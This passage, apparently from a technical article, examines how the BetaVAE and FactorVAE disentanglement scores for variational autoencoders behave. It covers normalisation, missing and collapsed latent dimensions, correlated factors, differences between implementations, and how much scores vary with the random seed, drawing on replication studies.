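where $N$ is the number of values, the sum counts each pair of values once, and $d_{ij}$ is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. This is half the proportion of pairs that differ. It is 0 when every image has the same category, and about 1/3 when three categories are equally common. Replacing $d_{ij}$ with the squared difference $(x_i - x_j)^2$ gives the usual variance, so the two definitions belong to the same family.

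*Relevance Factor VAE* also proposed a version that reverses the sampling, so the tester varies one factor, fixes the others, and records the dimension with the largest variance. In its experiments, this version agreed better with visual judgements of disentanglement. However, it needs a dataset that covers the combinations of factors densely, because the tester must find many images that differ in only one factor.

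### Why the variances need normalising

The dimensions of a VAE can have very different scales. The KL term pushes the variance of each dimension's distribution towards 1, but part of that variance is the encoder's noise, which the means don't include. The means of a dimension that carries little information therefore tend to vary little.

This matters when the encoder is imperfect. Suppose that one dimension tracks x-position with a standard deviation of 2 over the dataset, and another tracks scale with a standard deviation of 0.2. When the tester fixes x-position, the other factors still disturb the first dimension slightly, and it keeps 5% of its usual variance:

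| Dimension | Variance over the dataset | Variance with x-position fixed | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks x-position | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Tracks scale | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

Without normalisation, the scale dimension has the smaller variance even when the tester fixes x-position and lets scale vary freely. It also has the smaller variance when the tester fixes scale, so the vote table couldn't distinguish the two factors. Dividing each dimension's means by their standard deviation over the dataset correctly gives the x-position dimension the smaller variance when x-position is fixed.

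The BetaVAE procedure does not normalise the dimensions, and needs to less, because its linear classifier can give larger weights to dimensions with smaller scales. The FactorVAE score compares the variances directly, with no weights to compensate for differences in scale. If a dimension stayed constant when its factor was fixed, its variance would be zero at any scale, so normalisation matters only for the imperfect codes that real encoders produce.

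In Kim and Mnih's procedure, the classifier never receives the normalised latent vector. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* incorrectly describes the FactorVAE score as supplying this vector to a linear model. A linear model given that vector could still identify a missing factor by elimination.

### When more than one factor is missing

We can compare the two scores exactly for an ideal code that leaves out $m$ of the $K$ factors and gives each of the others its own dimension, where $1 \le m < K$. We assume that each batch has enough images to make sampling noise negligible, and that the tester has removed any collapsed dimensions.

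For the BetaVAE score, the classifier correctly identifies the $K-m$ encoded factors. When the tester fixes any of the missing factors, the inputs follow the same pattern, so the classifier can tell that the factor is missing from the code but not which one it is. The best it can do is always to name the same missing factor, which is right for one in $m$ of these cases. The score is

$$\frac{K-m}{K} + \frac{m}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{m} = \frac{K-m+1}{K}.$$

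For the FactorVAE score, the smallest variance is always in the right dimension when the tester fixes an encoded factor. For a missing factor, it occurs at random in one of the $K-m$ remaining dimensions. None of these dimensions receives more votes from a missing factor than from its own, so the classifier gains nothing from the missing factors. The score is

$$\frac{K-m}{K}.$$

With four factors, the formulas give:

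| Factors encoded | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

When any factor is missing, the BetaVAE score is higher than the FactorVAE score by $1/K$, the contribution of one factor. The FactorVAE score is much easier to interpret because it equals the proportion of factors that the code contains. But if it is corrected for chance in the usual way, it no longer has this interpretation. With one factor encoded, the FactorVAE score is 25%, which is the chance level, because the only dimension left always has the smallest variance. The corrected score would then be zero, even though the code contains one factor.

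The 2026 paper on soft-constrained optimisation also describes the BetaVAE score as more sensitive than the FactorVAE score to the overall information in the code. The table shows an important exception, since a code can lose one of its four factors and keep the same BetaVAE score while its FactorVAE score falls by 25 points.

Whether a disentanglement score should fall in this case is debatable, because a code with three clean dimensions and no orientation still meets the working definition of disentanglement. Sepliarskaia and colleagues therefore criticize both scores for failing to distinguish between the missing factors, since either score can then be low for a code that is disentangled by that definition.

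Kim and Mnih asked the broader question of whether the code has disentangled all the known factors. The FactorVAE score measures this consistently in the ideal case, but it combines how well the factors are separated with how many are covered. With four factors, a score of 0.75 could mean that the code separates three perfectly and misses one, or that it separates all four imperfectly. The BetaVAE score is hard to defend under either view, because it doesn't fall when one factor is missing but does fall for each additional one.

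### Why the tester must remove collapsed dimensions

Normalisation can let a collapsed dimension receive votes even though it carries almost no information. The dimension's means vary only slightly, but dividing them by their tiny standard deviation gives them a variance of 1, the same as in any other dimension.

Suppose that there are four factors, that the code encodes three of them, and that the tester keeps all ten latent dimensions. Seven of these have collapsed. When the tester fixes an encoded factor, its own dimension still has the smallest variance, so the classifier is right on three quarters of the votes. When the tester fixes the missing factor, assume that each of the ten dimensions is equally likely to have the smallest variance. It will then be in a collapsed dimension 70% of the time. These dimensions receive votes only from the missing factor, so the majority vote assigns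 them all to it. The score becomes

$$\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{7}{10} = 0.925.$$

In the earlier example of 800 votes, the classifier would be right 740 times instead of 600. The code contains exactly the same information as before, and the higher score comes entirely from seven useless dimensions. If the tester keeps $D$ dimensions in total, with $m$ factors missing and all the unused dimensions collapsed, the same reasoning gives

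$$\frac{K-m}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{D-K+m}{D}.$$

As $D$ grows, this approaches $(K-m+1)/K$, which is the BetaVAE score. So if the tester skips the first step, the fault that Kim and Mnih meant to repair returns. In a real model, the collapsed dimensions wouldn't all be equally likely to have the smallest variance, so the size of the effect would differ.

If the tester also skipped normalisation, a collapsed dimension would nearly always have the smallest raw variance, whichever factor they fixed, and the score would drop towards chance.

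Kim and Mnih remove dimensions whose encoder distribution has collapsed to the prior. A trained network rarely matches the prior exactly, so the tester has to choose a threshold. Locatello and colleagues estimated each dimension's variance from 10,000 random images and excluded dimensions with a variance below 0.05. This cut-off is reasonable when the prior has a variance of 1, but a dimension with a variance of 0.06 stays in the test and, after normalisation, counts as much as one with a variance of 1.

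### The comparison of models on dSprites

Kim and Mnih used the new score to compare their FactorVAE training method with the β-VAE. They trained both on dSprites with ten random seeds for each setting, and gave the two methods the same encoder and decoder architecture. These are the settings with the best average FactorVAE scores:

| Model | Average FactorVAE score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
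| FactorVAE (γ = 40) | about 0.82 | about 45 |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | about 0.73 | about 45 |

The similar reconstruction errors matter because Kim and Mnih wanted to show that the total correlation penalty could improve disentanglement without the loss of detail that a large β causes. It did so on dSprites, where FactorVAE models also scored well above an ordinary VAE with little increase in reconstruction error.

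The advantage of 0.09 is worth less than half a factor, since in the ideal case each factor contributes 0.25 to the score if the test has four factors and 0.20 if it has five. The images decoded from the best individual models are consistent with a difference this small. Both models captured x-position, y-position and scale, and both did poorly on orientation and shape, although the β-VAE did worse. Neither method could reliably capture shape, partly because a continuous latent dimension is poorly suited to representing three categories.

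An earlier workshop version of the paper gives some evidence that the missing-factor fault affected real comparisons. There, Kim and Mnih left shape out of both scores and found that β-VAE models had higher BetaVAE scores than FactorVAE scores. From visual inspection, they attributed this gap to missing factors. Their FactorVAE models captured all four continuous factors and scored similarly on both. In the later paper, the two scores were positively but far from perfectly correlated across models, so the choice of score could change which model ranked higher.

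FactorVAE had less of an advantage on a second dataset, 3D Shapes, which contains 480,000 colour images of objects in a simple room, with six known factors. The two methods had similar best average FactorVAE scores, and each produced at least one model with a perfect 1.00. FactorVAE still had a slightly lower reconstruction error, about 3,515 against 3,570. For many random seeds, the decoded images showed that both methods struggled to separate shape from scale, a problem that can't be seen from the best run's perfect score.

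Kim and Mnih also tested InfoWGAN-GP, a more stable version of InfoGAN. They gave it four continuous latent variables and one categorical variable with three values, which should have suited the shapes in dSprites. Its scores were low. The best run learned only scale, and it put information about position into the categorical variable. Kim and Mnih acknowledged that they hadn't tuned its architecture extensively, so the low scores are weak evidence against the method in general.

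This comparison, with its ten seeds and matched architectures, is more careful than the original test of the β-VAE, which discarded the lower half of its scores. But it still used a score that the same researchers had designed, on a small number of synthetic datasets. Locatello and colleagues later compared six training methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, and found that their scores overlapped heavily and that no method was consistently ahead.

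### The two scores side by side

The FactorVAE score's classifier has no hyperparameters, the settings that a tester has to choose. Kim and Mnih describe the score itself as free of them, but the tester must still choose a batch size, a number of votes and a rule for removing collapsed dimensions. Kim and Mnih found the score much less sensitive to its settings than the BetaVAE score.

| | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
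|---|---|---|
| Sampling | $L$ pairs of images; the factor's value is the same within a pair but can differ between pairs | $L$ images that all have the same value of the factor |
| Feature | Average absolute difference in every latent dimension | Index of the latent dimension with the smallest normalised variance |
| Classifier | Linear, with trained weights and biases | Majority vote from a table of counts |
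| Tunable settings | $L$, number of examples, optimiser, learning rate, starting weights, number of training steps | $L$, number of votes, sample size for the standard deviations, threshold for collapsed dimensions |

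## What must be known about the factors before either score can be computed?

Both scores compare a code with a list of factors that the tester supplies, so nobody can compute either from images alone. Higgins and colleagues assumed a simulator that renders images from chosen factor values, a balanced distribution of those values, and labels for at least some of the independent factors. In full, the two procedures need:

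- a complete list of the factors that matter
- the value of the chosen factor for every image in the test
- a way to draw images that share one factor while the others vary freely
- factors that vary independently of one another
- balanced coverage of the combinations of factor values

dSprites was built to meet these conditions, but collections of real images seldom do.

### The list of factors

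A factor that is missing from the list can't lower either score directly, however badly the encoder handles it. Take an encoder that captures x-position, y-position and scale perfectly, and nothing about orientation or shape. The earlier formulas for missing factors give it these scores:

| Factors on the list | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|
| x-position, y-position, scale | 100% | 100% |
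| The same three and orientation | 100% | 75% |
| All five | 80% | 60% |

The encoder is the same in every row. The 2017 test used the middle list, which omits shape, so the β-VAE's score of 99.23% is not evidence that the model captured shape. Two scores on the same dataset are comparable only if they were computed with the same list of factors.

The tester also has to choose how to describe each factor. A sprite's position can be described by x and y, or by distance and direction from the centre. A code that stores x and y is disentangled under the first description but entangled under the second, because moving the sprite straight outwards usually changes both x and y. Higgins and colleagues found that the β-VAE's position dimensions corresponded to x and y. They described such agreement with human intuition as very common but not guaranteed.

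Orientation is harder, because the image doesn't always determine it. The square and the ellipse are symmetric, so some images with different orientation labels are practically identical, and no encoder could separate them. This symmetry also made the square's rotation hard to predict in the test of factor values.

The symmetry also disturbs the scores in a less obvious way. The β-VAE's two rotation dimensions resembled a sine and a cosine that repeated once per turn for the heart, twice for the ellipse and four times for the square. At a labelled angle θ, an idealised cosine dimension would equal $\cos\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$ or $\cos 4\theta$, depending on the shape. Its variance over the whole dataset is 1/2. If the tester fixes θ and lets the shape vary, the variance that remains, averaged over angles, is

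$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{3},$$

or two thirds of the total. A dimension that follows the visible rotation faithfully would still move a great deal when the tester fixes orientation, and either score could be lower as a result. Testing on hearts alone would avoid this, but the test could then no longer include shape.

### Labels, matched images and coverage

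A simulator provides labels without manual labelling, and the scores can use many of them. Locatello and colleagues computed each FactorVAE score from 15,000 batches of 64 images, or 960,000 draws, which is more than the number of images in dSprites. Their BetaVAE score used twice as many draws because each example contained 64 pairs. The scores can be computed from fewer examples, but when they reduced the number from 10,000 to 100, the rankings of models became much less stable between runs, although the FactorVAE score was among the least affected measures.

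The tester needs labels only for the factor being fixed if the factors are independent, because choosing photographs that share one value of that factor leaves the others free to vary. If the factors are dependent, the tester also needs labels for the others, to stop them from changing together with the chosen one.

Two images in real data rarely have exactly the same value of a continuous factor, so the tester has to group the values into ranges. This does little harm if the ranges are narrow. If a factor is spread evenly, its variance within each range is 1% of its total variance with ten equal ranges and 11% with three.

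Kim and Mnih acknowledged that the images their score needs may be impossible to sample if a dataset doesn't contain every combination of factors. For example, if every small sprite in a dataset were a heart, fixing scale at its smallest value would also fix shape. In a batch of these images, the dimension for scale and the dimension for shape would both stay constant.

Rare values can distort the FactorVAE score even when every combination of factor values exists. Suppose that 1% of the portraits in a dataset show sunglasses. A random batch of 64 portraits contains no sunglasses with probability $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%. A dimension that tracks only sunglasses would then have zero variance whichever factor the tester had fixed, so it could receive the vote instead of the dimension that encodes the fixed factor. Normalising can't correct this, because zero divided by any standard deviation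 is still zero.

Coverage also affects what a model learns. Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on thinned-out versions of dSprites, with larger steps between neighbouring factor values, and its BetaVAE score fell as the steps grew. The smaller number of images can't fully explain this, because the same model learned a disentangled code from a subset that kept the small steps and was about 55% of the original size. A low score on sparse data may therefore be due to the data as much as to the training method.

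### When factors depend on one another

Kim and Mnih wrote that their FactorVAE score is "unsuitable for data with non-independent factors of variation". The BetaVAE score has the same limitation, since it also relies on fixing one factor while the rest vary.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of body height and foot length, which tend to increase together. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then among people of the same height, foot length has only $1-\rho^2$ of its overall variance, which is about 10% when ρ = 0.95.

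A perfect code would still get a perfect score, because its height dimension wouldn't vary when the tester fixes height. But suppose that lighting disturbs the height dimension, so it keeps 15% of its variance. That would be by far the smallest variance if the factors were independent, but when height and foot length are correlated, fixing height also reduces the variance of the foot-length dimension, here to 10%. The foot-length dimension then gets the FactorVAE vote, and the score can fall even though the encoder is no worse. The tester could avoid this by choosing a balanced set of images, provided that the collection includes enough tall people with small feet.

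Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, distinguish correlation from strict functional dependence, where some factors completely determine others. Their example is an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Two physical laws connect them:

$$R = R_0\big(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)\big), \qquad V = IR.$$

Here $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and α describes the material. Instruments can measure all four factors separately, but only two can vary freely. Height and foot length differ from these factors because each can still vary a little when the other is fixed.

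Functional dependence between factors can lower the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores even when the code is perfect. For this circuit, a perfect code would copy each of the four factors into its own dimension. Fixing the temperature also fixes the resistance, and vice versa, so the classifier would receive the same pattern in both cases and could tell which factor was fixed only half the time. It could still recognise current and voltage, so both scores would be 75%.

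Joshi and colleagues didn't test either of these scores. They concentrated on three other measures:

- MCC, which pairs each latent dimension with one factor and averages the correlations
- $R^2$, the share of the factors' variance that a regression can predict from the code
- DCI-D, the disentanglement measure of Eastwood and Williams

They also examined MIG, InfoMEC and T-MEX. They constructed the codes by formula instead of training networks, so any wrong result came from the measure rather than a failed training run.

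When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC came close to 1 even for codes that mixed all the factors. DCI-D fell close to 0 for mixed codes that kept all the information. Correlation didn't affect $R^2$ in this way, and the paper recommends it for correlated factors. However, $R^2$ can't distinguish a disentangled code from a linear mixture that contains the same information, so it can't replace a disentanglement score.

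The team also removed redundant factors from the code. When the missing factor was the cube of another, $R^2$ and DCI-D correctly stayed near 1. When it depended on two other factors jointly, as voltage does on current and resistance, none of the measures reflected the fact that the code had lost no information. The experiments did not include categorical factors, such as shape in dSprites, and codes from trained encoders may behave differently.

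### Why unlabelled images can't identify the right axes

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can remove the need for labels on every possible dataset by finding the correct factors from images alone. They showed that, for any distribution with two or more independent dimensions, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every dimension with every other and leave the distribution unchanged.

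The earlier code that mixed position $a$ and size $b$, two independent standard bell curves, is one example. Rotating the two by any angle θ gives others:

$$z_1 = a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta, \qquad z_2 = -a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta.$$

The joint density of $a$ and $b$ is

$$p(a,b) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so $(z_1, z_2)$ has exactly the same distribution as $(a, b)$.

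Suppose a decoder $g(a,b)$ produces the images. A second decoder could take $(z_1, z_2)$, rotate it back, and apply $g$. If both decoders receive codes from the same bell curves, they produce the same images with the same frequencies. The first decoder has separate dimensions for position and size, while each dimension of the second mixes position and size. Someone who has only the images can't tell which decoder produced them, however many images there are.

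The result also holds for factors that don't follow a bell curve. Rotating two uniform factors directly would change their distribution, because their square of possible values would become a tilted square. But one can convert each factor to a bell curve, rotate, and then convert back. The new dimensions are again uniform and independent, and each mixes both factors.

Disentangling is still possible in practice despite the theorem, because a training method may have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that happens to suit the data. The images alone aren't enough to confirm that it does, so the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores use labels to specify which axes count as correct.

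### Models trained on correlated factors

In the theorem's setting, the entangled and disentangled models fit the data equally well. Träuble and colleagues proved that when the factors are correlated, an entangled model fits better. A standard VAE draws its latent dimensions independently, so if one dimension stored height and another stored foot length, the decoder would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they appear in the data. Under the proof's assumptions, a model with independent latent dimensions can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled.

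To test this in practice, they made two factors depend on each other by sampling training images with probability

$$\Pr(c_1, c_2) \;\propto\; e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad d = c_1 - \alpha c_2.$$

Here $d$ measures how far a pair of values departs from a straight-line relationship, α matches the ranges of the two factors, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They used five pairs of factors from dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, a set of images of a robotic arm. For each pair and correlation strength, they trained 180 models using six VAE methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, with six settings per method and five random seeds per setting. This gave 2,880 models, and further experiments with extra supervision brought the total to 4,260.

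They measured how entangled each pair of factors was by training decision trees to predict the factors from the code. The result is higher when the predictions for two factors depend more heavily on the same latent dimension. These are the averages for three of the correlated pairs, with the median for the other pairs in brackets:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 (strongest) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
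|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and x-position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes. In one model trained with the strongest correlation, one latent dimension followed size and angle as they increased together, and another followed departures from that pattern. The effect is in the same direction but small on dSprites and MPI3D, so the evidence for the paper's general conclusion that these methods fail on strongly correlated factors comes mostly from 3D Shapes.

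The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, whether the test images were correlated or not. Averaging over the factors is only part of the reason. If a code made two of the six factors in 3D Shapes indistinguishable but separated the other four, either score would still be 83%. But when Träuble and colleagues tested only the two correlated factors, the measure from Eastwood and Williams tracked the entanglement, while the others still showed weak trends or none. Anyone who suspects that two factors are correlated should therefore examine that pair directly.

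### Should researchers use the scores to choose settings?

Higgins and colleagues recommended using the BetaVAE score to choose β when labels exist for at least a small subset of the independent factors. Without labels, they suggested inspecting latent traversals.

Locatello and colleagues objected that this brings supervision into a method that researchers describe as unsupervised. Anyone who has labels could also use them in training, so the fair comparison would be with methods that do. They also argued that trying several settings and reporting the best one shows only that a good model exists, which doesn't help a user without labels find it.

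They then tested how well such choices carry over. They chose the setting with the highest score on one random seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen setting on another seed. Over 10,000 trials, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random one this often:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different measure | 62.1% | 52.7% |

The trials drew from all the disentanglement measures in the study, not only the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. The 81.9% result supports the advice from Higgins and colleagues, since labels help to choose a good setting for the same data. The benefit mostly disappears on a new dataset, where 59.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Tuning on dSprites and then applying the same setting to unlabelled photographs is therefore unreliable.

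Locatello and colleagues also tried criteria that need no labels, including reconstruction error, the KL term and total correlation, but found no consistent relationship between these and disentanglement. Using a score to choose settings is reasonable when labels exist, but researchers should then describe the whole procedure as supervised, even if the training used no labels.

### Real data with partial labels

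If only some factors have labels, a tester can still compute either score for those factors. The tester should report the list of factors and the chance level with the score, which gives no evidence about the unlabelled factors. If a small random sample of images has labels but the tester cannot form matched batches, observational measures such as MIG are more practical because they use ordinary labelled images.

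A few labels can also improve the code itself. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two latent dimensions that mixed two correlated factors, then replaced those dimensions with a linear regression's predictions of the factors. On 3D Shapes with the strongest correlation, 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of the dataset, reduced the entanglement of size and viewing angle from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15. The linear method fails when the mixture involves more than two dimensions, or when a factor has no natural order, as with colour. For object colour and size, a small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the entanglement from 0.30 to 0.16.

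Another option is to train on pairs of images that differ in only one factor, without labels for which factor changed. Neighbouring video frames can sometimes provide roughly such pairs. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models this way on correlated versions of 3D Shapes, and many reached a perfect score on the measure from Eastwood and Williams, even when the correlation was strong. But they constructed the pairs from known factor values, and pairs from real video would seldom differ in only one factor.

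## How far do the numbers depend on the implementation and the random seed?

Two people who score the same encoder can get different numbers, because the original papers did not specify several settings. On dSprites, using different software to fit the classifier changes the BetaVAE score by about three points, and adding shape to the list of factors lowers it by 10 to 19 points. Retraining the same model from a new random seed can change the score just as much.

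### The published settings

Higgins and colleagues gave no value for $L$, the number of pairs in each average, so anyone who repeats their test has to choose one. Kim and Mnih used 200 pairs when they reran the BetaVAE score. Locatello and colleagues rewrote both scores from scratch for disentanglement_lib, a free software library released with their study.

| Version | $L$ | Classifier | Test examples | Images encoded |
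|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score, 2017 original | Not stated | Adagrad, learning rate 0.01, until convergence | 5,000 | Unknown |
| BetaVAE score, Kim and Mnih's rerun | 200 pairs | 10,000 Adagrad steps, 10 examples per step | 800 | About 40 million |
| BetaVAE score, disentanglement_lib | 64 pairs | Scikit-learn logistic regression, 10,000 examples | 5,000 | 1.9 million |
| FactorVAE score, 2018 original | 100 images | Majority vote from 800 votes | Not stated | 80,000 |
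| FactorVAE score, disentanglement_lib | 64 images | Majority vote from 10,000 votes | 5,000 | 960,000 |

The last column follows from the others, and the 40 million assumes that every training step used new examples. Kim and Mnih's BetaVAE test then encoded about 500 times as many images as their FactorVAE test. Their run times, about 30 minutes and a few seconds on a graphics processor, differ by roughly the same ratio. The BetaVAE score was probably slow because of the number of images, and fitting the classifier added little. (Their appendix gives the number of votes as 800 in one sentence and 500 shortly afterwards.)

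The library's logistic regression uses scikit-learn's default settings, which penalise large weights. A latent dimension whose means vary little needs large weights to affect the prediction, so this version of the BetaVAE score may miss a factor that the encoder stores in that dimension.

### How much the settings matter

Kim and Mnih found that the BetaVAE score kept rising as its classifier was trained longer, while the FactorVAE score was much less sensitive to its settings. They tested both scores on a single β-VAE, chosen at random and trained to convergence on dSprites, and repeated each measurement with ten random seeds. Because they used only one encoder, the test couldn't show whether different settings would change which of two encoders ranks higher.

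Fil and colleagues found a similar sign of undertrained classifiers. Scikit-learn's linear classifier gave higher average BetaVAE scores than their own on 3D Shapes (94.9% against 92.0%) and a simulated version of MPI3D (35.9% against 33.2%), as well as on dSprites. These gaps are small compared with the variation between the models they averaged, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points on dSprites.

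The choice of $L$ had a larger effect. Fil and colleagues tried $L$ = 16, 64, 128 and 256 pairs on dSprites. Larger values raised the average BetaVAE score, especially for PCA and ICA. They also brought the scores of β-VAEs with different β closer together, which made the score less useful for choosing between them.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the classifier must tell from a single latent dimension whether the pairs shared scale or x-position. Sharing x-position leaves the dimension's average difference at 1/3, and sharing scale lowers it only to 3/10. For factors that are uniform on $[0,1]$, the difference within one pair has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{18}$, or about 0.24, and averaging over $L$ pairs divides this by $\sqrt{L}$. If the classifier puts its cut-off halfway between the two averages, its accuracy is approximately

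$$\Phi\left(\frac{1/3 - 3/10}{2}\cdot\sqrt{18L}\right) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{L/200}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

| $L$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 61% |
| 64 (disentanglement_lib) | 71% |
| 200 (Kim and Mnih) | 84% |
| 256 | 87% |

The encoder is the same in every row. As $L$ grows, the accuracy approaches 100%, because with enough pairs the classifier can detect even a faint difference between two factors. A BetaVAE score computed with 200 pairs therefore cannot be compared with one computed with 64, unless the factors are so distinct that both values of $L$ give nearly perfect accuracy.

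### Is the FactorVAE score free of hyperparameters?

The FactorVAE score depends on hyperparameters, and Kim and Mnih measure in their appendix how sensitive it is to $L$ and the number of votes. Their description of the score as "free of hyperparameters" is true only of its classifier. According to Locatello and colleagues, Chen and colleagues objected to both the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores because they depend on hyperparameters.

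The number of votes mainly affects random error. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 1.4 points with 800 test votes and 0.6 points with 5,000. The batch size $L$ determines how precisely each variance is estimated. For a normally distributed dimension, the relative error of the variance is about $\sqrt{2/(L-1)}$, which is 14% with 100 images and 18% with 64. A smaller batch therefore produces more votes for the wrong dimension when the right one varies only slightly less than the others.

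The threshold for removing collapsed dimensions can matter much more, and Kim and Mnih's sensitivity test did not vary it. Locatello and colleagues describe a variance cut-off of 0.05, but the library function that removes dimensions compares the threshold with the square root of the variance, so a threshold of 0.05 removes only dimensions with a variance below 0.0025. The function's default threshold is 0, which removes no dimensions and so lets collapsed ones inflate the score.

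Suppose a representation separates four factors perfectly but stores orientation in a dimension with a variance of 0.04. The rule in the paper removes that dimension and gives a score of 75%, while the rule in the code keeps it and gives 100%. A fully collapsed dimension should fall below either limit, so the discrepancy affects only encoders that use some dimensions weakly.

### The 2021 replication

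The four-seed replication by Fil and colleagues also covered other values of β and a test that included shape. These are the means and standard deviations on dSprites for the fully connected network that the original experiment used, with PCA and ICA for comparison:

| Representation | All five factors | Without shape |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (β = 0.1) | 65.1 ± 5.0% | 81.9 ± 2.3% |
| Plain VAE (β = 1) | 64.3 ± 6.6% | 82.4 ± 5.8% |
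| β-VAE (β = 4) | 74.5 ± 15.1% | 89.1 ± 15.8% |
| β-VAE (β = 10) | 76.8 ± 11.4% | 86.9 ± 15.5% |
| PCA | 69.8 ± 4.2% | 89.0 ± 3.9% |
| ICA | 69.0 ± 1.7% | 83.9 ± 2.2% |

The best value of β is 4 without shape and 10 with it, but four seeds are too few to establish either result. When two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ seeds each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

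$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}.$$

Without shape, the β-VAE with β = 4 leads the plain VAE by 6.7 points, with a standard error of 8.4. With shape, it leads by 10.2 points, with a standard error of 8.2. These results are compatible with either a real advantage for the β-VAE or no advantage.

Fil and colleagues also got the same results with the disentanglement_lib version of the score as with their own code, so a programming error in their scoring code probably doesn't explain why they fell short of the original 99.23%. Changing the network made a large difference. With a convolutional encoder and decoder, which suit images better, the β-VAE often came close to 100% when shape was left out and reached around 90% with all five factors.

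They add that neither Kim and Mnih nor Locatello and colleagues got much above 80% on dSprites. But Kim and Mnih's β-VAE that ignored orientation scored 100% with shape left out, so at least some of the apparent failure to reproduce the original result comes from using a different list of factors.

A large β did not help on every dataset either. On the simulated version of MPI3D, β = 0.1 gave the best BetaVAE scores, followed by β = 1. Fil and colleagues suggest that these more complex images produce larger reconstruction errors, which change the balance between the two terms of the training objective, so β would have to be scaled to the dataset.

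### Seeds and settings across 14,000 models

Four seeds can show that results vary, but measuring how much requires many more. Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, with six regularisation strengths each. The regularisation strength is the weight on a method's penalty, such as β or γ. They used 50 seeds for every setting on eight datasets, which gives

$$6 \times 6 \times 50 \times 8 = 14{,}400 \text{ models}.$$

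All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent dimensions, and were trained for 300,000 steps. The team fixed this design in advance, and estimated that repeating the experiments would take almost three years on a single graphics processor. Four of the datasets were dSprites and three harder versions of it, with random colours, a noisy background, or patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The others were 3D Shapes, MPI3D, Cars3D (images of cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys).

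For each dataset, they measured how much of the variance in a score they could predict from the training method alone. If $s_{gi}$ is the score of model $i$ in group $g$, $\bar{s}_g$ is the group's average and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average, the proportion explained is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_g\sum_i (s_{gi} - \bar{s}_g)^2}{\sum_g\sum_i (s_{gi} - \bar{s})^2}.$$

Grouping the models by training method gives six groups of 300. Grouping them by both method and regularisation strength gives 36 groups of 50, and the models within each of these groups differ only in random seed.

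Averaged over the disentanglement measures, the training method explained 37% of the variance, and the method and strength together explained 59%. Locatello and colleagues attributed the remaining 41% to the seed. Their appendix gives a figure for each measure and dataset, and the full set averages slightly higher, at 43% and 64%. Leaving out MPI3D and one of the seven measures, the Interventional Robustness Score, gives exactly 37% and 59%, so the published averages probably date from before the team added these. These are the figures for the two scores:

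| Dataset | BetaVAE score: method | BetaVAE score: method and strength | FactorVAE score: method | FactorVAE score: method and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 31% | 64% | 49% | 55% |
| dSprites, random colours | 30% | 68% | 50% | 59% |
| dSprites, noisy background | 17% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| dSprites, *The Scream* | 90% | 93% | 78% | 84% |
| 3D Shapes | 33% | 61% | 14% | 53% |
| MPI3D | 61% | 91% | 50% | 80% |
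| Cars3D | 1% | 5% | 26% | 41% |
| SmallNORB | 68% | 87% | 60% | 82% |
| Average | 41% | 62% | 43% | 60% |

On average, the seed accounts for about 40% of the variance in either score, so the FactorVAE score is about as sensitive to the seed as the BetaVAE score, despite its simpler classifier. On dSprites, the seed accounts for 36% of the variance in the BetaVAE score. Since a standard deviation is the square root of a variance, the typical standard deviation between seeds at one setting is 60% of the standard deviation across all 1,800 models on that dataset.

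The remainder also includes random error in computing the scores. This error is probably small, because Locatello and colleagues computed the scores twice, with 10,000 examples each time, and the two runs ranked the models similarly. Most of the variation therefore likely comes from training.

The percentages don't show how large the variation is. On Cars3D, the seed accounts for 95% of the variance in the BetaVAE score, but this would matter little if nearly every model had almost the same score. The 90% for training method on the *Scream* images may mislead because one of the six methods, AnnealedVAE, did badly there, and a single failing method can account for much of the variance even if the other five score about the same. The share due to regularisation strength depends on the range of strengths tested, and a wider range would probably increase it.

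### Why the best run is a poor summary

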